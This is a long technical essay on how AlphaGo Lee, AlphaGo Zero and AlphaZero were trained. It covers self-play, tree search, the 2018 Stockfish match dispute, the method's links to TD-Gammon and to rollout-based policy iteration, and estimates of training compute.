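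According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, DeepMind then trained AlphaGo Lee's value network on the results of fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, whereas AlphaGo Fan's had learned from games played by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated this several times. Each new value network made AlphaGo stronger, so the next one learned how positions turned out under better play. This resembles Tesauro and Galperin's idea of training a network on the results of search, and it was a step towards AlphaGo Zero.

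Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay by a programmer who had reproduced AlphaGo Zero, describes the original AlphaGo as a single cycle of learning and search, run by hand. That description fits AlphaGo Fan well, but AlphaGo Lee's value network had gone through several cycles.

AlphaGo Lee also used larger networks, trained them for longer, and ran on 48 TPUs, Google's specialised processors. Its rating was 3739, compared with 3144 for AlphaGo Fan on many machines. In a 2017 talk, reported from the event by Andy Okun, the project's lead researcher David Silver said AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan a three-stone handicap. Silver cautioned that handicaps between programs do not translate directly into handicaps against people.

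AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four of the five games about 19 per cent of the time. The match is therefore stronger evidence that the program could compete with the best players than that it was better than them.

AlphaGo was leading in the fourth game until Lee's move 78, an unexpected move that many professionals admired. According to Wikipedia, Aja Huang, one of the program's main developers, said the policy network then failed to guide AlphaGo to the right continuation. A search that relies on a policy network can miss a good move when the network gives it too low a probability.

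### How much of the strength came from self-play?

For AlphaGo Fan, the best estimate of self-play's contribution comes from comparing the full program with a version that had the policy network and rollouts but no value network. That version used no self-play apart from the simulated games in its search. It was 487 Elo points stronger than Crazy Stone, and adding the value network gained another 474. By this measure, self-play accounts for about half of AlphaGo's lead over the best earlier program. The other half came from better imitation of human moves, together with the search and hardware that made use of it.

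Removing the human-trained policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 Elo points, considerably more than removing the value network did. The value network also depended on human games, because the self-play policy that generated its training data started as a copy of the human-trained network.

Still, AlphaGo probably needed self-play to beat Fan Hui, whose rating on the same scale was 2908. If the extra machines had added 250 points to the version without a value network, its rating would have been about 2670, which corresponds to winning about 20 per cent of games against him. This is a rough estimate, because only ten games connected his rating to AlphaGo's, and extra hardware may have had a different effect without a value network.

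AlphaGo Lee's 595-point gain over AlphaGo Fan came from the new training method together with larger networks, longer training and faster hardware, so self-play's share is unknown. That share may well have been greater than in AlphaGo Fan, because the value network now learned from games played at a much higher level. But AlphaGo Lee still used human games to train its policy network, so its victory over Lee Sedol couldn't show how far self-play would get without them.

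## How did AlphaGo Zero learn Go without human games?

DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Lee's value network on the program's own games. For AlphaGo Zero, it used the program's own searches to train the policy as well. Training started from random weights and repeated four steps:

1. For each position, a neural network gives a probability p for every move and a value v for the position.
2. A tree search of 1,600 simulations uses p and v to work out better move probabilities, π.
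3. The program chooses its move from π. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, z.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The adjusted network then guides later searches.

### How the search chooses what to examine

The network's inputs show where each side's stones are, where they were in the previous seven positions, and which colour is to play. It needs the history because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. The network outputs 362 move probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. It also outputs a value, v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win for the side to move.

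Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the tree. At every position s, it takes the move a with the highest score under the PUCT rule:

Q(s, a) + c_puct × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

This rule is almost the same as AlphaGo Fan's. Q(s, a) is again the average value of the simulations that made move a, P(s, a) is the network's prior probability for the move, and N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, or visits. The sum Σ N(s, b) covers all legal moves b, and the constant c_puct sets how strongly the search favours moves with a high prior and few visits.

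For example, suppose that a position has two moves and c_puct is 1. The first has a prior of 0.6, 10 visits and an average value of 0.50, and the second has a prior of 0.4, 5 visits and an average value of 0.55. The scores are

first move: 0.50 + 0.6 × √15 / 11 ≈ 0.71
second move: 0.55 + 0.4 × √15 / 6 ≈ 0.81

The next simulation therefore selects the second move. If that move's average stays at 0.55, the search selects it four times in a row before returning to the first.

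The older UCT rule has to try every legal move at least once, which would take more than 300 of the 1,600 simulations on an almost empty Go board. PUCT can skip moves with a low prior probability.

When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds the position and runs the network on it once. There is no rollout. The value v goes into the average Q of every move on the path, with its sign reversed for the other side's moves. After 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities:

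π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(s, b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much of π's probability goes to the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than average values. A move can have a high average by chance after two or three simulations, but it gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high as the search continues.

### What the network learns from

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

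l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

- **(z − v)²** is the squared error in predicting the winner. For each position, z is +1 if the side to move went on to win and −1 if it lost.
- **−πᵀ log p** measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. To compute it, multiply each π(a) by the logarithm of p(a), add up the results and reverse the sign. It is smallest when p equals π.
- **c‖θ‖²** is a penalty on large weights, which helps to prevent overfitting. θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is 0.0001. This c has nothing to do with c_puct.

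Suppose the search in the earlier example ends with 480 visits to the first move and 1,120 to the second. With τ = 1, π is 0.3 and 0.7, while p was 0.6 and 0.4. The policy term is −(0.3 × ln 0.6 + 0.7 × ln 0.4), or about 0.79, and would fall to 0.61 if p matched π. If v was 0.2 and the side to move won, the value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Training would therefore shift probability to the second move and raise v.

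AlphaGo Zero assigns credit to moves more precisely than AlphaGo Fan's policy training, which made every move in a won game more likely, including the blunders. Its search evaluates the moves in each position separately, so training can make a blunder less likely even if the player went on to win. Only the value target depends on the game's result.

### Why this is policy iteration

Tesauro and Galperin carried out a single step of policy iteration in backgammon because repeating it directly would have taken too long. AlphaGo Zero could repeat the step because it stored each improvement in its network. Its search turns the network's policy p into a better policy π, and it plays games against itself using π to find out how positions turn out under that policy. It then trains the network to predict both π and the results of the games, so the next search starts from a stronger policy and more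 accurate values.

The loop works only if the search chooses better moves than the network does alone, and in AlphaGo Zero the moves were much better. Silver and colleagues rated the final network at 3,055 Elo points when it played its most probable move without searching, slightly below AlphaGo Fan. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185. The gain during training was probably smaller, because each training search took less than a tenth as long.

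At the start of training, the network was random and gave the search nothing useful, so the first real information probably came from the ends of games. A game stopped when both players passed or after 722 moves, so even random play produced a winner, and the network could begin to learn which late positions were won. Searches that reached such positions could then find better moves slightly earlier. After three hours of training, the program concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its moves took account of territory, influence and which groups of stones could survive.

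Exact policy iteration is guaranteed to improve, but AlphaGo Zero's training is not, because its search is limited and its network can only approximate its targets. Earlier research gave reasons to expect that training would oscillate or that the network would lose what it had learned. Silver and colleagues saw neither problem, and progress was smooth throughout.

### Keeping the games varied

Since Go has no dice, DeepMind added randomness in two ways.

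AlphaGo Zero varied its self-play games partly through a temperature parameter, τ, which controlled how it chose moves from the search's visit counts. For the first 30 moves of each game, τ was 1, so a move with a quarter of the visits had a quarter of the probability of being played. After that, τ was close to zero, and the program always played the most visited move. This produced varied openings, each followed by strong play that tested how it turned out.

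The other was random noise in the priors at the position where each search began:

P(s, a) = 0.75 × p(a) + 0.25 × η(a)

The numbers η(a) add up to 1 and come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to divide a total at random. DeepMind set its parameter to 0.03 so that a few moves would get most of the total. If a move has a network probability of 0.001 and receives a noise share of 0.2, its prior rises to about 0.05, and the search will examine it properly. If the move is bad, its average value drops and it gets few further visits. The noise therefore lets the search consider neglected moves without forcing the program to play them.

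### Testing each new network

Self-play, training and testing ran at the same time on different machines. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far, with both using 1,600 simulations per move. The new network took over generating self-play games only if it won more than 55 per cent. If the games were independent, a network no better than the current best would pass only about 2 per cent of the time. A network 35 Elo points better, which corresponds to a 55 per cent win rate, would pass about half the time. This was a much stricter test than the four-game matches in Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing.

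The best network produced games in blocks of 25,000. To save time, the program resigned when a position looked lost. DeepMind had it play out 10 per cent of games regardless, to check that it wasn't resigning winnable ones, and adjusted the resignation threshold to keep such mistakes below 5 per cent.

Each training step used 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games. AlphaGo Fan's value network had overfitted when trained on every position from a fixed set of games. AlphaGo Zero also used every position, but new games kept replacing the old ones. At about 180 positions per game, the shorter of its two training runs used each position less than twice on average.

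### The two training runs

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Network size | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Opponent in the main match | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master |
| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

In the shorter run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. It then won 100–0 against the exact version that had played Lee Sedol, with the same two-hour time limits and on much less hardware. If the games were independent, that score implies with 95 per cent confidence a true win rate of at least 97 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 600 Elo points.

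AlphaGo Master was a tougher opponent and a more informative comparison. It used the same kind of network, the same search method and the same self-play algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started with human games, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-crafted features and rollouts. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. Master's rating was 4,858, which was 327 points below AlphaGo Zero's. That gap predicts a win rate of about 87 per cent for AlphaGo Zero, close to the 89 per cent it achieved in their match.

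Silver and Hassabis (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero* that the method was more powerful because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrained it. The ratings suggest that this explains only a small part of the improvement. AlphaGo Zero finished 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, but Master, which still used human games, had already gained 1,119 of those points. Most of the improvement therefore came from things that Master and AlphaGo Zero shared, including a better network design. The remaining 327 points may not all be due to dropping human knowledge, because AlphaGo Zero also dropped the rollouts.

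The ratings are also a poor guide to how AlphaGo Zero would do against people. DeepMind included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo were unrealistically high. But no human player was rated anywhere near 5,185, so ratings that high still depend on games between programs.

### Would human games have helped?

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as in the shorter run on the KGS games between strong amateurs. It learned to predict the human's move and the winner. When both networks guided a search, the human-trained one was better at first, but the self-play one overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting what people would do:

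| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

Always guessing an even chance would give an error of 0.25. Silver and colleagues wrote in their main text that the human-trained network was also better at predicting the winners of professional games, but their data table shows the opposite.

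A network can predict human moves better than another network and still play worse. Imitation rewards a network for copying people's mistakes, while self-play can reward moves that few people would consider. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard professional corner sequences, then dropped some of them in favour of new variations. Silver and colleagues suggested that it might have learned a kind of strategy different from that of human players. The results fit this suggestion, but prediction rates alone can't show how different its play was.

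The comparison shows that self-play beat imitation of this collection of games, not that human games are harmful or useless. The collection contained 160,000 amateur games, about a thirtieth of the number in the shorter self-play run. To prevent overfitting, DeepMind also gave the prediction of the winner only a hundredth of its usual weight when training on human games, which may have made that network worse at predicting winners. A more direct test would have started one self-play run from the human-trained network and another from random weights, with everything else equal. The comparison with Master comes closest to this, but Master also had different inputs and used rollouts.

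### What knowledge remained

AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but people still gave it some knowledge of Go:

- **The rules.** The program knew which moves were legal, what position each would lead to, when the game was over and who had won. The search depended on this, because it had to work out the consequences of moves without playing them.
- **A scoring method for unfinished games.** Human scoring assumes that players have settled the borders of their territory. Self-play training used Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a definite score to any final position.
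- **The shape of the board.** The network processed its input as a 19×19 image, so it started with the information about which points were next to each other.
- **Symmetry.** Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of the position. DeepMind used this to get eight training examples from each position, and it randomly rotated or reflected positions during the search.

AlphaGo Zero had less built-in knowledge of Go than earlier programs. It had no inputs for liberties or ladders, and it did not use the rule against filling in one's own eyes, which all earlier Go programs had used. As a result, it learned ladders surprisingly late.

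DeepMind also made choices that do not count as knowledge of Go but still helped. It took the network design from research on image recognition and tuned the search settings to maximize the playing strength of a network from a preliminary run. For the longer run, it retuned them using the network from the shorter one. Both networks started from random weights, but they trained with settings tuned on earlier networks.

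In a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, wrote that programs using reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". But Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington thought it unclear how far the method would apply to other problems. DeepMind tested it on two other board games with its next program.

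### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. It trained a separate network for each game, using almost the same settings for all three. The main changes from AlphaGo Zero were:

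- Since chess and shogi games can end in draws, v estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning.
- AlphaZero made no use of symmetry, because pawns move in only one direction.
- The latest network always produced the self-play games, without having to win a test match.
- Searches during training used 800 simulations instead of 1,600.
- The noise parameter depended on the typical number of legal moves, with values of 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go.

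Chess looked less suitable than Go for a convolutional network, with its local pattern detectors, because a queen can cross the whole board in one move and a pawn's options depend on its row. The results of the first matches were nevertheless impressive:

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8 | 28, 72, 0 |
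| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 60, 0, 40 |

Stockfish had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, and Elmo was the 2017 computer shogi champion. Training times were short in large part because 5,000 specialised processors produced the games.

AlphaZero's Go result shows that AlphaGo Zero's test matches and use of symmetry were not essential. They may still have helped, since AlphaZero trained on more than four times as many games. In chess, KnightCap had learned little from 600 games of self-play in the 1990s. AlphaZero played more than 70,000 times as many, with added randomness, a far larger network and a different kind of search.

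AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Silver and colleagues suggested that its search suited a neural network because it averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out. Minimax instead carries the single best-looking value up the tree, which often has a large error. If 100 positions are equally good and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average will typically be off by about 0.01, while the highest estimate will be about 0.25 too high. This may help explain why neural networks had struggled in earlier chess programs, though DeepMind did not test this by using the same network in both kinds of search.

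### The argument over the Stockfish match

The 100-game match gave each program one minute per move. Stockfish had 64 processing threads and 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, published the objections of Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors:

- **Time.** Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into deciding when to spend extra time on a critical move, and a fixed minute per move made this useless.
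- **Settings.** The program ran with far more threads than its developers had properly tested, and with too little memory for that many.
- **Version.** The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- **Hardware.** AlphaZero ran on custom processors that nobody could buy, so Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans".

Romstad expected a match under more normal conditions to produce many more draws, although he thought AlphaZero could have played better with more work. The researcher Jose Camacho Collados, quoted in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), also found the time limit odd, since most competitions let players divide their time over the whole game. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had used a supercomputer while Stockfish had run on something like his laptop. This was an exaggeration, since AlphaZero had used thousands of processors in training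 but played the match on a single machine with four.

DeepMind answered most of these objections with a new match of 1,000 games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) reported the results. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship. Stockfish also had 32 gigabytes of memory for positions and a database of solved endgames, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018). AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

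ChessBase, a chess news site, described the result of the new match as roughly the same as before, at +104 Elo points. But McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, gave the score as 574.5 to 425.5, a lead of about 52 Elo points, compared with 100 in the first match. The share of draws rose from 72 to 84 per cent. Romstad was therefore right that the original conditions had probably exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but the new match left little doubt that it was stronger than Stockfish 8.

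AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong book of prepared openings. The hardware objection is harder to settle, because each program was designed for a different kind of processor. Silver and colleagues compared each of AlphaZero's four processors to a Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy. AlphaZero still won when they gave it a tenth of Stockfish's time, which is roughly like playing on hardware a tenth as fast. Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of its time.

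DeepMind ran all of these matches itself. It reported none against the recently released Stockfish 10, which McGourty noted might do better. By then, outside programmers were trying to reproduce the method in an open-source program called Lc0. Pete reported that Lc0 was already competing against Stockfish and other leading programs in Chess.com's computer championship.

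## What did AlphaGo Zero keep from TD-Gammon, and what was new?

TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero both started from random weights, chose the moves for both sides and learned from the games that resulted. Described this briefly, they look like the same method a quarter of a century apart. The accounts by Tesauro and by Silver and colleagues allow a closer comparison:

| Part | TD-Gammon | AlphaGo Zero |
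|---|---|---|
| Player in training games | The current network, for both sides | The best network so far, guiding a search, for both sides |
| Starting weights | Random | Random |
| Inputs | Raw board at first, plus hand-crafted features from version 1.0 | Stones in the current and previous seven positions, and the colour to play |
| Network outputs | Chances of four results | Expected winner, and a probability for each of 362 moves |
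| Training target for values | The next estimate in the game, and the result after the last move | The result, for every position |
| Training target for moves | None, since moves follow from the values | Each move's share of the search |
| Source of variety | Dice | Random choice among good moves early in the game, and noise in the search |
| Search in matches | None at first, two or three plies from version 2.0 | Monte Carlo tree search |
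| Search in training | None | 1,600 simulations per move |

Like TD-Gammon, AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play from a random start. Like Tesauro's raw-board networks of 1991, it used no expert features. Both programs also relied on the complete rules of their game. Tesauro pointed out in 1995 that a program can simulate a whole board game and so produce almost unlimited experience, whereas a program that learns to trade has only a fixed amount of market history. AlphaGo Zero's search depended even more on being able to simulate the game.

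### Temporal differences dropped out

AlphaGo Zero's value training doesn't use temporal-difference learning, the method TD-Gammon is named after. Suppose a network gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning in one position and 55 per cent in the next, and White goes on to win. TD-Gammon with λ = 0 would lower the first estimate towards 55 per cent, while AlphaGo Zero would raise it towards 100 per cent because White won.

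AlphaGo Zero's learning rule can be described as TD(λ) with λ = 1, although that setting drops TD learning's distinctive idea of correcting one guess with a later one. Tesauro had moved in the opposite direction, from λ = 0.7 to λ = 0.

Training on the game's result gives the network a noisier but less biased target than training on its own next estimate. If White really has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the result of a single game misses that value by 40 or 60 percentage points. The next estimate is usually much closer, but it includes the network's own mistakes. In backgammon the noise is large because the dice keep the result uncertain until late in the game. Go has no dice, strong players convert winning positions more reliably than weak ones, and the noise could average out over AlphaGo Zero's millions of games. The result was therefore probably a better target in Go than in backgammon,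 although Silver and colleagues did not report a comparison.

AlphaGo Zero still learns from later estimates when it adjusts its move probabilities. Its search averages the network's estimates of positions several moves ahead, and training then shifts the probabilities toward the moves the search favored. Training corrects the network's values using the results of games.

### Search moved into training

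Tesauro contrasted TD-Gammon, which used its computing beforehand for training, with chess programs that used theirs for deep search during a game. He thought the two approaches could complement each other. From version 2.0, TD-Gammon also searched during matches, but the results of those searches did not change its weights. In AlphaGo Zero, every search in a training game produced a training example.

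Learning from the program's own search was the largest change from TD-Gammon, but the general idea is older than either program. Samuel's checkers program and KnightCap had learned from lookahead, and Silver co-wrote a 2009 paper on a chess program that learned from the results of its own searches. In this respect AlphaGo Zero is closer to Samuel's program than to TD-Gammon.

The earlier programs used search to improve a value function. AlphaGo Zero also used search to train a policy, which determined which moves later searches would examine. A good move found in one search could therefore reduce the work needed in thousands of others. TD-Gammon had no separate policy, and had little need for one because there were only about 20 legal moves per roll.

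### The precursor that DeepMind named

These similarities don't show that DeepMind took anything from TD-Gammon. The best written evidence on this question is the account of earlier work in the AlphaGo Zero paper's methods section. Silver and colleagues cite TD-Gammon there as the backgammon example in a list of games where self-play had worked, which also includes chess, checkers, Othello, Scrabble and poker. They also cite Tesauro and Galperin's rollout paper as an example of using a learned value function in a simple Monte Carlo search.

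"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" also says that all the earlier self-play programs it lists relied on hand-crafted features or feature templates. This is true of the version of TD-Gammon that played the famous matches, but not of the TD-Gammon networks that took only the raw board as input. Those networks are the most similar to AlphaGo Zero of anything on the list.

For the policy training, Silver and colleagues named a different precursor, the classification method that Lagoudakis and Parr (2003) proposed in *Reinforcement Learning as Classification*. A short companion paper by Lagoudakis and Parr, *Approximate Policy Iteration using Large-Margin Classifiers*, sets out the steps:

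1. Choose a sample of situations.
2. In each one, simulate every possible action many times, following the current policy afterwards.
3. Label the situation with the action that had the best average result.
4. Train a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels, to predict the best action in situations outside the sample.
5. Use the classifier as the new policy and repeat.

The second and third steps are the rollouts that Tesauro and Galperin used in backgammon. The last two steps store the improvement, so the next round can start from a better policy. The method learns no value function. Lagoudakis and Parr wanted to avoid one because changes meant to improve a value function, such as adding new features, sometimes made the resulting policy much worse.

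The method used a statistical test to handle noisy simulations. If pushing a pendulum to the left was clearly worse than the alternatives, but the simulations showed no clear difference between pushing right and doing nothing, the classifier received a negative example for pushing left and no positive example for either of the other actions. Starting from random actions, the method learned to balance the pendulum in one or two rounds with about 200 sampled situations.

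In a harder task, Lagoudakis and Parr trained a policy to ride a simulated bicycle to a target a kilometre away. They needed about 5,000 situations when they sampled them evenly, but as few as 1,000 when they sampled those the improved policy would meet. Tesauro had suggested that self-play has a similar advantage.

AlphaGo Zero's policy training becomes very similar to the classification method if its temperature is close to zero, because the search then puts nearly all its probability on one move, which acts as a label. The main differences are that AlphaGo Zero replaced the simple rollouts with a tree search and also learned values. Silver and colleagues saw a forerunner of the value training in a later version of the classification method, which had set a record in Tetris. They also mentioned a 2014 project that trained a network to imitate tree search in Atari games. That search never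 used the network, so it couldn't improve as the network did.

Lagoudakis and Parr credited Tesauro and Galperin with the first use of rollouts to improve a player during a game, although Galperin had already done this on his own in 1994. The documented link from backgammon to AlphaGo Zero is therefore Tesauro and Galperin's rollout paper, not the learning rule that made TD-Gammon famous.

### A second group reached the same scheme

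Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, described a method called expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The expert is a tree search and the apprentice is a neural network. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches them, and the apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices. The improved apprentice then guides the expert's next searches.

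This loop is nearly the same as AlphaGo Zero's. Anthony and colleagues published their first version, which had only a policy network, after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it appeared. They say that they and DeepMind developed the same algorithm independently.

They also tested some steps that Silver and colleagues did not test separately, including the choice of training target. A network trained to predict each move's share of the search was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained to predict only the chosen move, even though the two predicted the search's choices almost equally well. The shares show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so training can focus on decisions where a mistake matters more.

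Another test measured how much a trained network helps the search. The search guided by the network won 97 per cent of games against the unguided search, although it ran at half the speed. Doubling the simulations instead of adding the network raised the win rate to only 56 per cent.

The most relevant experiment compared expert iteration with the kind of search-free self-play training used for AlphaGo Fan's policy network. Both methods started from the same network, and over five runs expert iteration learned faster and produced stronger policies. Anthony and colleagues measured training time by the number of network evaluations, which leaves out the computation used by the search's random playouts, so the comparison may somewhat overstate expert iteration's advantage. It is still the most direct evidence that search inside the training loop improves learning.

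Their final program won 75 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59 per cent when MoHex ran 100,000. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Olympiad since 2009, using a hand-written program that proved certain moves inferior. A newer version, about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board, was not available for testing.

Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as their 9×9 Hex program. Hex on a board that size is far simpler than full-board Go, but their result shows that the training loop can work without DeepMind's resources.

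Anthony and colleagues did not cite TD-Gammon. They arrived at the method through imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert, and asked what to do when no expert is good enough. They also drew on the 2016 AlphaGo paper, for instance by training their networks on only one position from each game. So the two groups worked independently but shared a recent starting point, which makes the coincidence less surprising.

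### The people who connect the two programs

Silver had worked with TD learning before AlphaGo Zero. He wrote his 2009 doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning and search in Go at the University of Alberta, where Sutton and Martin Müller worked, and the three later published the paper on RLGO, which used TD learning. Matthew Lai, another member of the AlphaGo Zero team, had used TD learning in a chess program for his 2015 master's thesis. The team is therefore unlikely to have overlooked TD learning when it decided to train on final results.

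TD-Gammon also influenced Go programming directly. Schraudolph and colleagues began by copying Tesauro's approach in 1994, and Silver and colleagues noted that NeuroGo built on Schraudolph's work. The AlphaGo Zero paper presents NeuroGo and RLGO as earlier examples of self-play learning in Go. This is good evidence that the idea of learning Go through self-play came partly from TD-Gammon, even though the learning rule later changed.

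In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton called TD-Gammon the precursor of AlphaGo and said that in some sense AlphaGo was "merely a scaling up of that process". He added that the scaling was considerable and that there had been a further innovation in the search.

Sutton also said that AlphaGo had waited for the final outcome of each game, whereas AlphaZero had used TD learning. He seems to be mistaken about AlphaZero, which, like AlphaGo Zero, trained its value estimates on the final result. Sutton has a stake in the question because he developed TD learning, and he told Patel that AlphaZero's success fitted his worldview, in which simple, general methods win.

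In his textbook, Plaat instead describes AlphaGo as the culmination of decades of work by many researchers, and counts Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning as two separate paradigm shifts. He recalls that game programmers had long considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful.

### Is "the same idea, scaled up" a fair description?

Sutton's comparison with TD-Gammon is accurate about self-play and the learned value function. It fits AlphaGo Zero better than the AlphaGo he was discussing, because AlphaGo Zero, like TD-Gammon, did not begin by imitating human players as earlier versions of AlphaGo had.

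Some of AlphaGo Zero's changes had little to do with size. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Lee's network design with AlphaGo Zero's by training four networks on the same two million self-play games. Replacing the older layers with residual blocks, which add their input to their output, gained more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one gained about 600 more.

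The residual networks were also much deeper, so part of the first gain may have come from scale. The second gain did not, because one combined network replaced two of similar size. The combined network was faster in the search, and Silver and colleagues thought that learning both tasks together also gave it a more useful representation of the board.

Training a large modern network on Go by TD learning, from random weights and with no search during training, would settle the question, but neither Tesauro nor DeepMind reported such an experiment. The training of AlphaGo Fan's self-play policy came fairly close. The policy improved considerably without search, but it started from human games and trained for only a day. Together with the Hex comparison, this suggests that a scaled-up TD-Gammon would have learned to play Go much better than the programs of the 1990s, but probably not as well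 as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero is better described as a combination of TD-Gammon's way of generating experience and a form of policy iteration that grew out of rollouts, both run on a scale that was not possible for Tesauro or for Lagoudakis and Parr.

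## How much did computing grow, and how much of the gain does it explain?

AlphaGo Zero's longer training run took roughly four billion times as much computing as training TD-Gammon 2.1. Improvements in method also mattered, though they can look minor next to a factor that large. Within about two years, the programmer David Wu had reduced the computing needed to train a superhuman Go program by a factor of about 50, mainly through better methods.

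### Estimating the two training runs

Neither Tesauro nor DeepMind published a total number of operations, but both published enough detail to estimate one. Nearly all the computing went into choosing moves in self-play games, so the total is roughly the number of games, times the moves per game, times the positions evaluated per move, times the operations per evaluation.

TD-Gammon 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games. Tesauro and Galperin put a normal game at 50 to 60 moves, with about 20 legal options each time. The network had a little over 25,000 weights, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so one evaluation takes about 50,000 operations. This gives

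1.5 million games × 55 moves × 20 positions × 50,000 operations ≈ 8 × 10¹³ FLOP

Adjusting the weights after each move adds perhaps a tenth. The true figure may be a few times lower, because most inputs are zero in any one position and a program can skip them.

Tech Monitor reported that Tesauro's IBM RS/6000 workstation could play about 300,000 training games a month. By the estimate above, that rate requires about 6 million operations per second. The processors Tesauro and Galperin used a few years later could do at most about 100 million per second, so the estimate is plausible for an older machine running below its top speed. At 300,000 games a month, version 2.1 would have needed five months.

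For AlphaGo Zero, the operations per evaluation follow from the network's design. In the longer run, the network had 78 large layers and a few small ones. At each of the board's 361 points, a large layer combines 256 numbers from each of nine neighbouring points into 256 new numbers. That takes 9 × 256 × 256, or about 590,000, multiplications and as many additions. Over the whole board and all 78 layers, one evaluation takes about 33 billion operations. Each simulation in the search needs about one evaluation, so the total is

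29 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations × 3.3 × 10¹⁰ operations ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

The figure of 200 moves per game is an assumption, because Silver and colleagues did not report the average. The amateur games that trained the first AlphaGo averaged 184 moves. If AlphaGo Zero's games averaged 250, the total would be about 4 × 10²³.

Other details could lower the total. The program kept the useful part of its search tree from one move to the next, and if those saved simulations counted towards the 1,600, it ran fewer new ones. The longer run also stored evaluations of positions reachable by different move orders. The total could plausibly be off by a factor of two in either direction.

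Very little of this computing went into changing the network's weights. The longer run had 3.1 million training steps of 2,048 positions each. Learning from a position takes about three times as many operations as evaluating it, so the steps together took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.2 per cent of the total. The test matches between new and old networks took another 4 per cent. Almost all the rest went into producing games to learn from.

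The same method gives about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP for the shorter, three-day run, which used a network half as deep and a sixth as many games.

The two main estimates differ by a factor of 3.7 billion, or about 32 doublings. Over the 24 years from 1993 to 2017, that is one doubling every nine months. The doubling time is much more reliable than the ratio. If the ratio were ten times too high or too low, the doubling time would still be between eight and ten months.

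### How published estimates compare

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI training runs, lists TD-Gammon at 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP, less than a quarter of the estimate above. The two figures are probably for different versions, because Epoch AI dates its entry to May 1992, before version 2.1 existed. Version 1.0 played about 300,000 games, for which the calculation above gives 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP.

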